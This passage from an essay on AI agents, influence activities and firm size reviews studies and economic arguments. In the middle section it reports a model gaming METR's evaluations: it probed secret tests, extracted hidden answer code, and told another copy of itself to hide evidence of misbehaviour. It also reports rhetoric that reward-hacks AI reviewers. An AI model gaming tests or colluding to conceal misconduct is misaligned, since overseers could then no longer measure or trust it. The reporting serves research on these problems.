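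Shen and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, around a hub, in flat groups or in random networks. The structure made little difference to the results. In some versions, they told some or all of the agents to ignore ethics. In the organizations with the best combinations of business and behaviour scores, often either all or none of the agents had these instructions, which suggests that conflicting instructions make a group less effective. The researchers did not measure whether agents with different instructions tried to sway each other, which would have been a closer test of influence.

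The effect also varied by model and setting. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two settings but persisted in news recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had low behaviour scores whether it worked alone or in a group, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending its emails in the right format. Dividing up work can therefore weaken a shared goal, but it doesn't always, and better models may avoid some of the damage.

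### Effort aimed at the test

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found this while trying to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

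The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the suspect results removed all the data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The boss in the worked example faced the same trade-off when she considered ignoring the report. METR also couldn't subtract the exaggeration, because it didn't know which of these tasks the model could have solved honestly.

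Like Ruth's certificate, this effort targeted the evaluator and made the candidate harder to judge. But the model worked alone, with no rival and no boss to persuade, so it is evidence of a related failure rather than of influence activities themselves. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR gives no figures for how often this happened. If the other copy complied, the two would be cooperating to mislead the people who oversee them. Patel expected a similar problem between AI managers and shareholders.

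### Can presentation sway an AI judge?

Polishing a report helps the writer only if the judge rewards polish. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges do, using 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference. A model rewrote each paper once in confident language and once in hesitant language, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six AI reviewers then scored both versions.

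| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

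Every AI reviewer favoured the confident version, by ratios from 1.3 to 7. Whether the English was native or non-native had much less effect. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed their verdicts, but only because they accepted nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the confident version by the widest ratio, yet it agreed with human reviewers more closely than the humans agreed with each other, so a judge can be accurate on average and still be easy to sway.

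The reviewers seem to have punished hesitation more than they rewarded confidence. All six scored the hesitant versions below the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. An agent that describes its doubts honestly may lose to one that leaves them out. This is the pressure behind signal jamming, where a subordinate has to exaggerate just to avoid being marked down. The size of the effect is less certain because the hesitant versions contained about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, and a careful reader might reasonably take that much hedging as a sign of weak evidence.

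Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested which kinds of presentation affect AI reviewers' ratings. They used models to rewrite 120 papers into 4,080 versions, which they gave to five AI reviewers. Versions that emphasized favourable comparisons in the results were 13 percentage points more likely to get an acceptable rating than versions that played them down. The difference was 12 points between bold and cautious claims of novelty, and 9 points between broad and narrow claims about where the results apply. Fancier vocabulary made little difference. The rewriting models could reorganize text, tables and captions, so some versions may have differed slightly in substance.

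The benefit of polishing depended heavily on which AI did it. When Claude Opus 4.8 improved all aspects of a paper together, the share of acceptable ratings rose by about 9 points, compared with about 1 point for GPT-5.5. In Frankel and Kartik's model, such differences matter because a judge who cannot tell skilled polishers from unskilled ones cannot subtract the right amount for polish.

Li and colleagues also used a stricter prompt, which demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told the AI reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to rhetoric. Because they did not reliably follow the instruction, a designer's ability to write rules into an AI judge's prompt may not make the judge better than a human boss at commitment.

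Formatting can sway AI judges even when every word is the same. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges preferred text with headings, lists and similar formatting in 73 to 97 percent of 30 pairs, while two human readers averaged 57 percent. *Judging the Judges* found almost no effect from the order in which the judge saw the answers, a bias that earlier research had emphasized. An organization could easily remove the advantage by stripping out formatting before the judge reads the text. Removing excessive confidence would be harder, because the judge needs to know how sure an agent is.

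Persuasion can depend on substance as well as style. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested AI models as legal judges, with other models arguing before them. In all eight direct contests, the advocate given the arguments from the original case won more often than the one without them. A judge that responds to better arguments is doing its job, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's defence of advocates, so how often a judge changes its mind can't by itself show a weakness.

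These experiments estimate how much an agent could gain by polishing its reports, and such a gain is a necessary condition for influence activities. But the researchers decided what to polish, so none of the experiments tests whether an agent that needed an AI judge's approval would choose to spend effort on polishing.

### An AI manager under pressure

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), people with something to gain lobbied an AI authority. A version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees, who talked it into selling goods at a loss in the first phase. For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving discounts and free items so readily. The manager set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it.

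After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. The manager refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. These gave up the revenue from an item entirely, whereas a discount only reduces it. The pressure from customers had partly shifted to kinds of generosity the manager still allowed. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thought this might have happened in spite of the manager.

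Some customers also tried to influence who would be in charge. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company supported one choice, and Claudius accepted the claim. Claudius later announced that a member of staff had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to reinstate the AI manager.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. The manager added little independent judgement because it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, Claudius, and shared many of its weaknesses. A fixed procedure worked better. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, which usually raised prices and lengthened waits but made its offers more realistic.

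Project Vend is evidence of influence, but the lobbying came from people. The agent, Claudius, had no private stake in a customer's refund, yet it passed hundreds of requests up to its manager. An agent can therefore pass on other people's lobbying even when it has nothing to gain. The trial had no comparison group, and Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which may account for part of the improvement.

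## Would cheaper internal politics let one organization keep growing?

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai reasoned that companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people, eventually cancelling out the savings from size. A company without internal conflict would avoid most of those costs, he argued, and could grow much larger. Looking only at efficiency, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. He thought some countries might foresee this, nationalize all their productive resources and put them under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader or a small group. They could then outcompete countries unwilling to do the same.

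One of the savings Dai had in mind comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose the only maker of engines sells to the only maker of boats. An engine costs 20 to make, the rest of the boat costs nothing, and the number of boats sold is 100 minus the price. If the companies are separate, each adds its own markup. The engine maker charges 60, the boat maker charges 80, and they sell 20 boats for a joint profit of 1,200. A merged company would charge 60, sell 40 boats and earn 1,600, and customers would also gain from the lower price.

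But the two companies could get the same result without merging. The engine maker could sell engines at cost in return for a fixed fee of 800 to 1,200, which would leave neither company worse off than before. Bargaining costs may prevent such a deal today. If AI agents made the deal easy to negotiate and enforce, the boat maker would have less reason to buy the engine maker.

### Internal costs and market costs

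Dai's argument covers only half of Coase's comparison, the cost of organizing work inside a firm, and leaves out the cost of using the market. Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph tend to make firms larger because they make it cheaper to direct work from a distance. In a footnote, he added that most inventions change both kinds of cost. If the telephone reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organizing work inside a firm, it would make firms smaller.

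Suppose an activity costs 10 to organize inside a firm and 8 to buy on the market. If AI reduces the internal cost to 4 and the market cost to 3, the firm should still buy the activity, even though organizing it internally has become much cheaper.

The same numbers can show how large the firm will be. Suppose the first activity a firm takes on costs 1 to organize, the second costs 2, and so on up to 10 for the tenth, and that AI reduces all these costs by the same proportion. The firm takes on each activity that costs no more to organize than to buy.

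| Situation | Internal cost of the tenth activity | Market cost of any activity | Activities inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| AI reduces internal costs only | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| AI reduces both | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| AI reduces both, internal costs by more | 2 | 3 | 15 |

Dai's conclusion resembles the second row, in which market costs stay the same. In the third row, the firm shrinks slightly because market costs fall by 62.5 percent while internal costs fall by 60 percent.

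Even in the second row, the firm stops at 20 activities because each one still costs more to organize than the last. One firm could take over everything only if this increase stopped or stayed too small to matter. Removing lobbying might not be enough, since even loyal agents face delays and have limited time to read reports.

### Cheaper markets

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them, all at very low cost. They expect this to significantly change what firms make and what they buy. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once and keep negotiating for as long as its owner pays for the computing power. Cheaper search may matter more than cheaper negotiation. In the game of dividing a dollar, a second supplier eliminated nearly all the waste, and an agent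 that searches widely is more likely to find one.

Easier negotiation doesn't make the two sides honest, however. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information strategically to get better prices, which can prevent worthwhile trades even when the parties negotiate quickly. A firm whose agents share a goal would avoid this problem, so its advantage over the market should be greatest where private information matters most.

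Agents may also create new market costs. When AI makes it easy to apply for a job with a customized letter, employers receive more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers may respond to better search by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues note that the internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, though many economists had expected it to.

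Some recent work nevertheless predicts smaller firms. *Going Headless?* (2026) considers companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. Customers bought these bundles because combining parts from separate suppliers usually cost more than the bundle's premium. If an AI agent can combine the parts, customers will pay mainly for those it cannot easily assemble. *The Headless Firm* (2026) also argues that the efficient size of a firm may shrink, partly because knowledge goes out of date faster, which makes a wide range of in-house skills expensive to maintain. But it predicts that the change will be uneven, because governance requirements and the cost of replacing a company's main record-keeping systems will keep many activities together.

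Accountability may keep some organizations from breaking up. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) accepts that agents make markets cheaper to use, but points out that an organization may have to defend an AI system's output as its own action. For example, a bank that buys credit assessments from an outside agent could still have to justify its decision to an applicant it turned down.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) emphasizes the other side of Coase's comparison, the cost of coordinating within a firm. AI agents might reduce this cost so much that a firm could maintain a wider range of capabilities and compete in many more industries. If the firm's cost of producing each additional unit also fell as it used more agents, its industry would tend to become more concentrated.

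### Can one centre know enough?

Even a firm without politics needs information. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the information needed to run an economy, because much of it is local, changes quickly or is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI weakens this objection because it can record knowledge that only the person on the spot used to have, and can process far more information in one place.

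They use the example of a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café and its ovens can still earn money from them if negotiations with headquarters fail, so she has a stronger reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. As long as only she knows this, headquarters gains nothing by owning the ovens, since it can't use them well without her. If AI can record what she knows and pass it on, headquarters can own the ovens and coordinate her café with the others.

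In their model, central ownership is certainly better when

coordination multiplier > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + fallback share × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

*N* is the number of cafés, and *K* is the number of cafés headquarters can keep track of. The coordination multiplier is how many times as much a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters runs her café together with others. The fallback share is how much of that effort's value she could realize without headquarters. With 100 cafés and a fallback share of 0.2, coordination has to make effort about six times as valuable if headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés. If it can keep track of all 100, just over 1.2 times as valuable is enough.

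The model leaves out influence activities. In the model, headquarters receives local knowledge undistorted once AI can transfer it, but a human manager who expects to lose her independence has a reason to withhold what she knows. An AI manager with no private stake would have no such reason. It also wouldn't need to own the ovens to work hard, which removes the model's main argument for local ownership. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still think AI agents may need some independent authority, because nobody can plan for every situation.

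Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss other limits. People may remain better at rare cases with little data, and some decisions can't wait for an answer from a distant centre. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals take minutes to arrive. But the rover still belongs to the organization that sent it, so the delay is a reason to delegate decisions rather than to have separate firms. Merger law limits size more directly, and other laws may require a human to make certain decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the cases that are hard to centralize to become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves.

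They find early signs of centralization in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart's central managers, not its store managers, decided what each store would stock. The share of American retail sales going to the four largest firms (the four-firm concentration ratio) rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent.

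These trends began long before AI agents existed, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that they may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also report that firms investing heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales, not in employees. A firm that sells more without employing more people may have faced little additional office politics.

### Profit and loss as an outside check

A central AI could know all the relevant facts and still pursue the wrong aim. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel gives this as a reason one "gigafirm" might not take over the economy, even though he expects firms to become much larger. He takes the argument from Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*.

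Branwen's concern about central planning is how a planner finds out that it is wrong, not whether the plan can be computed, since companies already solve planning problems with millions of variables. A company can't wait for its final profit or loss to judge every decision, so it uses quicker internal measures, such as the number of daily users, which are useful but may be misleading. Bankruptcy is a slow and crude test, because a large company like Sears may take decades to fail, and the failure doesn't show which of billions of decisions was at fault. But a company can't avoid bankruptcy just by scoring well on its own measures.

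A shared goal does not replace competition as a check on mistakes. Suppose every copy of a delivery company's AI tries to maximize long-term profit and assumes that customers care mainly about speed. The copies cooperate perfectly and make deliveries faster, but customers would have preferred fewer broken parcels. If there is a competitor, customers leave and the company learns of its mistake. If there isn't, customers have to put up with the damage, and profits may remain high.

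This is a stronger argument against a single firm than against very large firms, since a company could operate in a hundred industries and face a competitor in each. The national economies that Dai imagined would also compete with each other, but a country can survive bad economic decisions for much longer than a company can. Branwen similarly argues that cultures die out so rarely that competition between them does little to remove mistaken practices.

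Patel thinks the balance may shift towards larger firms as AI improves, because an AI firm could copy its successful parts exactly and get feedback sooner. Human companies can't do this, and Branwen notes that a spun-off division may lack whatever made its parent successful. Copying could help competitors just as much, but Patel expects firms to have an advantage in data and models that others cannot legally copy.

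### Who lobbies whom?

However large such an organization became, people would still decide its AI's goals. Dai's AGIs follow the wishes of a chief executive, a national leader or a small group. These people, and everyone with access to them, have private interests. An executive may want to save a product she created, a large shareholder may own one of the suppliers, and an official may want a new factory in his home region. One sentence in the AI's instructions could settle questions that hundreds of managers used to decide separately.

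This could make each act of lobbying more wasteful. In the worked example with a weight of 0.8, a person with a private stake of 1 loses 0.32 units of work. Ten people who each lobby over one decision lose 3.2 units in total. If a single instruction settles all ten decisions and one executive gains from all of them, her stake is 10 and she loses 32 units. She might save time by having her own AI write her requests. But if everyone did so, the people in charge could receive as many requests as employers now receive job applications, and learn little from any of them.

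Shareholders would find it hard to tell whose wishes the AI was following. Patel expects an information gap between insiders who run the firm and its shareholders, and this gap would let insiders shape most of what shareholders learn. Shareholders could have their own AI read the company's records, but they would need complete records, and insiders with something to hide would have a reason to withhold them.

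Large firms would also have more power to lobby governments. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic concentration can turn into political power in this way, especially when the same firms' AI systems shape what people find and read. They think the danger depends less on centralization itself than on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account.

A state that put all production under one AGI would lose an important remedy for influence activities. A conglomerate can sell a division whose managers keep asking for money, but this state would have no independent company to buy one of its divisions. The state could still limit officials' discretion with fixed rules, as Milgrom and Roberts recommended for rulers, if the officials could not easily rewrite them.

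Politics at the top wouldn't necessarily stop an organization from growing. If ten directors compete for benefits that double when the organization doubles in size, the standard model of a contest for a common budget implies that they waste twice as much in total but the same amount per activity.
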